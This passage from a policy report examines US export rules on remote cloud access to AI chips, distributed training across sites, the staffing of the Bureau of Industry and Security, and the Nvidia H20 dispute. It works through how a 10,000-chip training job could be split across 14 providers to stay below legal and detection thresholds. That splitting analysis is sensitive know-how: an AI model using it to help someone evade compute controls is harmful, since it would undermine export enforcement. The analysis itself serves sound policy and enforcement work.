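It is also unclear whether an operator has to add separate customers' computing power together. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would have 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.7 million combined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule and advises companies to document how they count.

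BIS says the rule also applies when a data centre serves an unrestricted company that is training models for a restricted one or providing models to it. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot, and 2% of its subscribers are Chinese companies. A lawyer has to decide whether all 1,000 chips count or only the share that serves those subscribers. If only the share counts, an engineer has to measure it, which is difficult when each chip handles requests from dozens of users at once.

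### Splitting a job between accounts and providers

Someone who wanted to hide the 10,000-chip job could divide it up. Divided 14 ways, it would use about 714 chips in each place.

| Arrangement | Chips in view | Aggregate TPP | Operations over the whole job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One provider, one account | 10,000 | 158 million | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| One provider, 14 accounts, viewed separately | 714 per account | 11.3 million | 2.2 × 10^24 |
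| Six providers in turn, 15 days each | 10,000 per provider | 158 million | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 14 providers at the same time | 714 per provider | 11.3 million | 2.2 × 10^24 |

If all 14 accounts are with one provider, the provider may notice that they share a payment method, an administrator or a pattern of use, and add them together, which is ordinary work for a fraud team.

Moving the job from one provider to the next would keep each provider's count of operations below the EU threshold. It wouldn't avoid the American threshold, because each provider would still supply 158 million TPP while running the job. The customer would have to copy the partly trained model to each new provider, but that takes little time compared with 15 days of training.

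Using 14 providers at once keeps each of them below both thresholds. The sites might still legally count as linked, since the customer's software would make them work as one. But no provider would see more than 714 chips, so it would be hard to show that any of them knew about the link. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, each site's share of the job would draw less than 1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, and BIS told exporters in 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

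Only someone with records from several providers could add the pieces together. A chip seller that supplies many data centres will now collect information about how each one checks its customers, although this may not include customers' names. Governments could collect more. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would show how many chips each site has. To find the job split 14 ways, investigators would also need to know who rents the chips and whether the 14 customers have the same owner.

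### Whether distant sites can train one model

Dividing a job among 14 providers is useful only if the sites can train a model together. In the usual method, each group of chips works on different examples, and all the groups combine their updates to the model after every step. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, has 200 gigabytes of updates. An H100's links to its neighbours could carry that much in less than half a second. A connection of 1 gigabit per second would take:

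200 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,600 seconds

This is almost 27 minutes. If each training step took 10 seconds of calculation, the chips would be busy less than 1% of the time.

The developer can instead give each site a full copy of the model and let it train alone for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue training from the result. If they do this every 500 steps, each round has 5,000 seconds of calculation and 1,600 seconds of communication, so the chips are busy 76% of the time. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 reduces the communication to 400 seconds and raises the busy time to 93%. These percentages are slightly too high, because combining updates among 14 sites can require each one to send nearly twice as much data, but sites can also keep calculating while they exchange updates.

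Even if the chips stay busy, the model may be worse, because the sites' copies of it drift apart while they work separately, and combining them may lose some of what each has learned. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with eight groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The result was encouraging, but their models had at most 400 million parameters, so it didn't show that the method would work for frontier models.

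Later projects have used similar methods on much larger models. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 machines across three continents. The company reported that the chips were busy 83% of the time when the machines were spread across continents and 96% when they were all in the United States. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join without approval.

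A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only about 1/65 as many as the 10,000-chip job. These projects therefore don't show that anyone can train a frontier model over ordinary internet connections. But a government or large company with 14 reliable sites of 714 chips each would have an easier task than these projects, which had to deal with many small participants who could leave at any time.

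Large companies can also avoid slow connections. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, using its own network to combine updates in the usual way. At 100 gigabits per second, the 200 gigabytes in the example would take 16 seconds instead of 1,600. Companies usually train across sites because one site lacks enough power or space, and they have no reason to hide it. A customer trying to train in secret would find it harder to arrange fast private links across 14 unrelated providers.

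Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, is easier to spread across sites. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which distant sites can do separately. They only need to receive updated copies of the model occasionally and send back text. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

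Rules that assume one large site are therefore already unreliable for models well below the frontier. They still have some force for the largest models, because spreading training across sites takes more time and money and increases the number of people who could expose it. The "linked data centers" provision is meant to cover training across sites. The remaining problem is finding the links, especially when the customer makes them without telling the providers.

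### Recognising training from the outside

Providers can't normally read a customer's job, so they would have to recognise training from indirect evidence such as bills and network records. A customer who rents the same 10,000 chips for 90 days might be training a model or running a popular chatbot, and the provider couldn't tell which from the bill alone. Network records help somewhat, because a chatbot exchanges many small messages with users, usually more by day than by night, while each site in the 14-site example would send a large burst of data about every hour and a half. A network engineer could look for those bursts, but regular backups can produce a similar pattern.

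Power data is more informative. The detectors described earlier separated training from other work with about 97% to 98% accuracy in their developers' tests, but none of those tests used a cloud provider's billing records. Detectors that use the chip's own readings would also be less reliable where customers rent whole machines, because those customers could falsify the readings.

Splitting a training job across sites hides its size better than its type, because the chips at each site still run ordinary training steps. A good detector could therefore identify the work at all 14 sites as training. But many honest companies run training jobs on 714 chips, so the provider would still need to know who the customer was and what it was doing elsewhere. With reinforcement learning, some sites might only generate text, so a detector could correctly classify their work as inference and miss that it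 was part of a training job.

The November rule also creates a classification problem that these detectors weren't designed for. It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products or videos for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems designed or used to generate new content don't qualify. Companies train recommender systems too, so a detector that flags training would also flag permitted work. An engineer might be able to distinguish recommender systems from language models by their memory use, since recommender systems often rely on very large tables of users and products. A provider that only reads the customer's declaration can't tell whether the same chips are also used to train a language model.

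### Legal and engineering judgments

Most providers first need lawyers and compliance staff to find out which customers are restricted. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists a review of customers' ownership among the most urgent tasks. Ownership records don't always settle the question. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group as including companies that people in China own or control, while the licence requirement refers to headquarters and ultimate parents. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control. If a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singapore start-up and appoints half its board, a lawyer has to decide whether the start-up's chips count.

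Lawyers also have to decide whether an old contract broke the 50% test, whether to report it, and what information new contracts should require from customers. Compliance officers can then run the checks, keep the records and file the monthly reports. They can calculate total TPP from a list of chips and a datasheet, as National Law Review did.

Once customers share machines or sites, a cloud engineer has to determine how many chips a customer could reach, whether two data centres work as one, and whether the scheduling software enforces the limit the lawyer has promised. Judging whether 14 small sites could train a particular model requires experience with distributed training, because the answer depends on the model, the connections between sites and how much lost efficiency the customer would accept.

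Some questions, such as how to interpret "linked data centers", need both lawyers and engineers because the legal term has a technical definition. Most modern cloud sites have some digital connection to one another, so if every connection counted, a provider's whole network would be one data centre for this purpose. If only sites already running a joint job counted, a provider could wait until after a licence check to join them. A lawyer who didn't know how easily software can connect two sites might choose this narrower reading without noticing the problem, while an engineer might find the broader one more accurate but not realise how many ordinary customers it would affect. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way sites are added together as key issues for companies to raise.

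## How engineers and policy specialists work together

After comments on the November cloud rule close in January 2027, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to decide what "linked data centers" means. To do that well, they need lawyers and engineers, on staff or available to consult, and managers who act on their advice. BIS has had trouble both getting these experts and acting on what they say.

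### Staffing and delays at BIS

*Export Controls* (US Government Accountability Office, 2025) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grew from 403 funded posts in 2013 to 585 in 2024. Export Administration, the unit that writes rules and reviews licence applications, gained only one post, going from 217 to 218. Export Enforcement, which investigates violations, grew from 171 to 247, and most of the other new posts went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. Over roughly the same period, the number of licence applications BIS processed in a year rose from 24,782 to 37,943, or from about 114 to 174 for each Export Administration post.

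The auditors also found that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016. BIS told them it had used a model to work out how many people it needed, but it did not give them the model. BIS's workload figures also leave out how long each task takes, so although outsiders can see that the licensing side was short of staff, they can't say how many engineers or licensing officers it lacked.

Many of those people have since left. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics, reports that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers, several engineers and senior advisers, and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing.

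Licences also take longer, with the average rising from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 62 days in 2025. Most of that slowdown came before people started leaving, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 60 days for 2024.

The 62-day figure may also understate the delay, because it covers only applications that BIS finished. If BIS decided 90 applications in 30 days each and left 10 others waiting for a year, its average would still be 30 days. The head of a trade group for companies that do business in China told NPR that some cases had waited more than a year, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026).

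Some of the delay may have little to do with staff numbers. One current and two former employees told NPR that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, personally screens every application. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or roughly 120 per working day, so five minutes on each would take him ten hours a day. Bloomberg's sources differed slightly, saying that he insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence and had software to speed up the checks. A person familiar with BIS's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog and pointed instead to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

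If applications really are waiting for the under secretary's review, hiring more engineers would only lengthen the queue. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many employees had left BIS, whether reduced staffing explained the delays, and whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The answers would help show whether the delays come from too few staff or slow decisions. Warren is a critic of the administration, and the 20% staff loss she cites is for the whole Commerce Department, not BIS alone.

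### Engineers, licensing officers and investigators

BIS has too few people in several jobs, and hiring more for one job would not fill the gaps in the others. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reports that industry officials complained specifically about a shortage of licensing officers. Some licensing officers are engineers, so BIS may have lost technical knowledge when 15 licensing officers left.

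The evidence of overwork is clearest for investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives an average of 23 cases per field agent in one place and 26 in another, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. BIS also had only 12 officers overseas, who carried out about 88% of its 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025. Each officer averaged about 135 checks, on every kind of controlled goods.

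When an export enforcement agent finds a suspicious shipment, an engineer has to establish whether the goods needed an export licence. Engineers also testify in court and explain why a technology matters for national security, which helps agents choose cases and obtain warrants. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 33 technical staff supporting about 150 criminal investigators.

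BIS asked for 193 more investigators in its 2026 budget and said that 19 more technical specialists would keep the ratio similar. But the ratio would have worsened from one specialist for every 4.5 investigators to one for every 6.6. Keeping it the same would have taken about 42 new specialists.

Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that Congress gave BIS $235 million for 2026, a 23% increase but well short of the $303 million the agency had requested. Most of the new money was for enforcement. Kessler asked for far more in 2027 in his testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Enforcement would grow from 299 posts to 669, and Export Administration would gain 38 engineers and other technical experts. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, puts the number of new domestic agents at 290,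 more than seven for each new technical expert.

BIS wants more engineers, but its need for investigators is much greater. Its figures are also a poor measure of demand for AI chip expertise, because the 2026 request includes chemists and biologists. The bureau could fill all these posts without hiring anyone who understands memory bandwidth.

Even a well-staffed bureau can fail to act on what its staff find. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former employee alleges that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that their directors did nothing. Former staff also said they could no longer add companies to the Entity List, which places extra export restrictions on foreign firms. These sources are anonymous, but the Federal Register shows that BIS added no companies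 to the list for more than a year after 9 October 2025.

Kessler replies that enforcement has become much tougher, with penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but penalties are a poor measure of capacity. One settlement, with the software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Large cases also often take years, so some of the credit probably belongs to people who have left.

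### Who wrote the influential work

Public biographies give a rough idea of how the field's authors were trained. The table covers eight works that propose or test a hardware mechanism, analyse a chip rule or estimate smuggling. It lists only authors whose training is easy to establish.

| Work | Authors | Training |
|---|---|---|
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Lennart Heim, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, Cullen O'Keefe | Computer engineering; computer science; law and economics; law |
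| RAND, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* | Heim, Daniel Gonzales | Computer engineering; physics |
| CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips* | Onni Aarne, Tim Fist, Caleb Withers | Computer and data science; aerospace engineering and politics; security studies |
| IAPS, *Location Verification for AI Chips* | Aarne | Computer and data science |
| Proposal for checking samples of a training run | Yonadav Shavit | Computer science |
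| *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* | August Ning, David Wentzlaff | Computer architecture |
| Estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 | Erich Grunewald, Fist | Computer engineering; aerospace engineering and politics |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Tom Kimpson | Physics |

Ten of these 13 people trained in computing, engineering or physics, which counts against Ansari's complaint that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote almost all of the literature. But he may still be right about chips, since only Ning and Wentzlaff specialize in chip design. Most of the others had a general technical education and learned about AI hardware later.

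The selection favours engineers because works about mechanisms attract people who can design them. A list of the best reporting on smuggling would contain more linguists and investigators. The table also leaves out people who don't sign their work, such as the officials who chose the export thresholds and the Nvidia engineers who designed chips to fit under them. They have probably had more influence than anyone listed. Biographies also don't show who contributed what to a joint paper. Hadfield and O'Keefe may have worked only on the legal questions, or may have changed the technical proposals by asking who would have the authority to use them.

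Three of the 13 appear more than once. This could mean that a few people with mixed skills can do a lot in a small field, or equally that funders and think tanks keep going back to people they know.

### Ways of bringing expertise into government

An engineer on the permanent staff can answer a colleague's question the same day and may remember why an earlier rule failed. Agencies lose that knowledge when people leave. Nine of the senior officials who left Export Administration after the start of 2025 had been at BIS for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties.

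Secondments and fellowships are faster than permanent hiring. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US agency can borrow someone from a university or nonprofit for up to two years and then extend the loan. The home institution can keep paying the salary, which helps an agency that can't match industry pay. A loan suits a job with a clear end, such as drafting a threshold, better than routine licensing, where a newcomer may leave soon after learning the work. The Act doesn't cover ordinary companies, so BIS can't use it to borrow a chip designer from AMD. Even if it could, it would have to keep that person away from any rule that affected AMD's sales.

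The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets advice from industry through its technical advisory committees. Their members know current products better than most officials can, but they have conflicts of interest. For emerging technologies, BIS also works with the Defense, Energy and State departments on a steering committee and publishes notices asking for comments. Public consultations also reach critics and smaller firms, but they often come after officials have settled on an approach.

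These channels may be getting weaker. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, reports that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. This could reduce companies' influence over the rules, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is short of staff who might provide the advice that companies give now.

Interviews are the easiest way to obtain expertise. The guide to ping-based location verification drew on interviews with seven professors. People who had spent years measuring network delay could quickly tell its author which methods worked, because another field had already studied the problem. The professors were less likely to know how much of the exchange Nvidia's firmware could handle, or whether a data centre operator in Malaysia would open its firewall to an American landmark server. The author would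 have needed a firmware engineer and someone who knew the local industry to answer those questions.

Technical advice can also get lost between departments, even when they have plenty of expertise. The Defense, Energy and State departments review export licences alongside BIS, and their specialists often propose conditions on how a buyer may use the goods. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after an interagency committee had agreed to them. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from only five, and that those conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the sale. The Defense officials learned of the removals only when they looked up the licences as precedents.

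Energy officials had trouble getting information from BIS, which writes reports on the reliability of foreign buyers but keeps them on a classified site that few people in other departments can open. Reviewers don't always know that a report exists. Some recommended denying a licence just to start a formal dispute, because BIS then had to share more information. Giving the Energy Department's existing engineers access to the site would probably fix this, but hiring another engineer would not.

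### A physicist in Congress

Bill Foster, a House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, is unusual among technical specialists because he makes policy decisions himself. He has a doctorate in physics from Harvard and spent more than 20 years at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. He designed several computer chips as a scientist before entering Congress in 2008.

That background was useful when the semiconductor industry called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. Foster could ask Nvidia's representatives how the chip would respond to a ping and judge their objections himself, instead of having to trust either the industry's engineers or the bill's supporters.

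But the bill did not depend on a chip designer in Congress. Senator Tom Cotton, a lawyer and former army officer, introduced the Senate version before Foster and his colleagues introduced theirs. He could rely on published work by people such as Brass and Aarne, and needed to understand only the basic principle. Foster's knowledge mattered most once opponents began disputing the details.

### The H20 dispute

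The same proposals caused trouble for Nvidia in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely.

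Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for controlling them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in such features would give hackers a target. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a US government project from the 1990s to encrypt phone calls in a way that officials could decrypt with stored keys. A researcher found a flaw in the chip, few customers wanted it, and the government abandoned it.

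Engineers could have clarified part of the dispute by explaining that a chip can prove its location without having an off-switch. Chinese engineers could also have taken an H20 apart and examined its firmware. Finding a hidden off-switch would have settled the question, but finding nothing would not have, because a circuit could be hidden among a modern GPU's tens of billions of transistors, and Nvidia could add new functions later through a firmware update.

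People who knew Chinese politics and the chip market could explain much more about the dispute's timing. About two weeks earlier, the United States had agreed to let H20 sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more processors from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. A security investigation gave buyers a reason to hesitate without a government ban.

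The regulator may still have been worried about security, since members of Congress were proposing to track chips. But Chinese officials later told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. This makes it less likely that the alleged backdoor in the H20 was their only concern, and suggests that better technical evidence from Nvidia would not have been enough to restore sales.

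Lawyers could add that Chinese cybersecurity law let the regulator demand an explanation and supporting documents, so Nvidia had to answer on the regulator's terms. If the company described its chips' abilities differently in Washington and Beijing, it would risk having each government quote what it had told the other. Arguing that Nvidia could add location checks with a simple firmware update helped the company's American critics in Congress, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to suspect that Nvidia had already done so.

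Location verification may still be a good policy, but an engineer who assessed only whether it was feasible would miss the diplomatic problem, which is a large part of its drawbacks. To address this problem, designers might let customers inspect the firmware, or keep the location function completely separate from anything that could disable the chip.

A dispute from later in 2025 involved even less engineering. On 30 September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed firms own. This closed an obvious gap, since a listed firm could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. Days later China announced sweeping limits on rare earth magnet exports and cited the rule as part of its justification. The United States then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. According to Bloomberg's sources, career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be difficult to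 implement, although the person familiar with BIS's operations disputes this. China might have restricted rare earths anyway, but predicting its reaction required knowledge of trade negotiations and of which American industries depended on Chinese magnets.

### Do the same people need to know both?

Clarke's interviews, both 80,000 Hours reviews and the MATS findings suggest that people who combine technical and policy knowledge are hard to find. Many people in the field consider these "bridge" people the scarcest of all. Staffing records can't confirm this, because BIS counts agents, engineers and vacant posts, but no agency counts employees who understand both chips and rule-making. Employers may also overestimate the need for such people if they remember the rare candidate who could do everything and overlook that two ordinary candidates could have done the job together.

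BIS's criminal cases support the rival view that a team of specialists does just as well. Neither the agent who gets the warrant nor the engineer who understands the processor needs to know how to do the other's job. The team works because everyone knows what to ask the engineer, usually whether the goods needed a licence.

Specialists can also learn a small part of someone else's job when they need it, as lawyers did when they converted the cloud rule's threshold into a number of H100s.

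Teams struggle more when nobody has identified the question they need to answer. Before the 2023 chip rule, a lawyer could have correctly judged the wording enforceable, and a chip architect could have correctly confirmed that a limit on arithmetic performance would slow training, but the H20 would still have been legal. Someone also had to ask how well the best permitted chip would generate text, and whether officials would object to that. A person who knew both policy and chip architecture would have been more likely to ask.

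A procedure might have worked without someone who bridges engineering and policy. For example, before BIS publishes a threshold, it could be mandatory to search for the best chip the threshold would still allow. Procedures are easier to keep than people, but they mostly catch the kinds of mistakes people have made before, and that search would not have uncovered the problem of remote access through the cloud.

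The best test would be to give the same draft rule to several teams, some with a person who understands both engineering and policy and some with only specialists, and see which found more loopholes. Nobody appears to have done this. Until someone does, the case for including people who understand both fields is strongest for new rules and unfamiliar technologies, and weak for licensing and enforcement, where the questions are mostly settled.

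Government may already have had more people who understand both chip technology and the law than participants in the recruitment debate assume. Someone who reviews chip licences for ten years learns a good deal about both, whatever their degree was in. In little over a year, BIS lost nine senior officials with that much experience, and a fellowship can't produce replacements nearly as fast.
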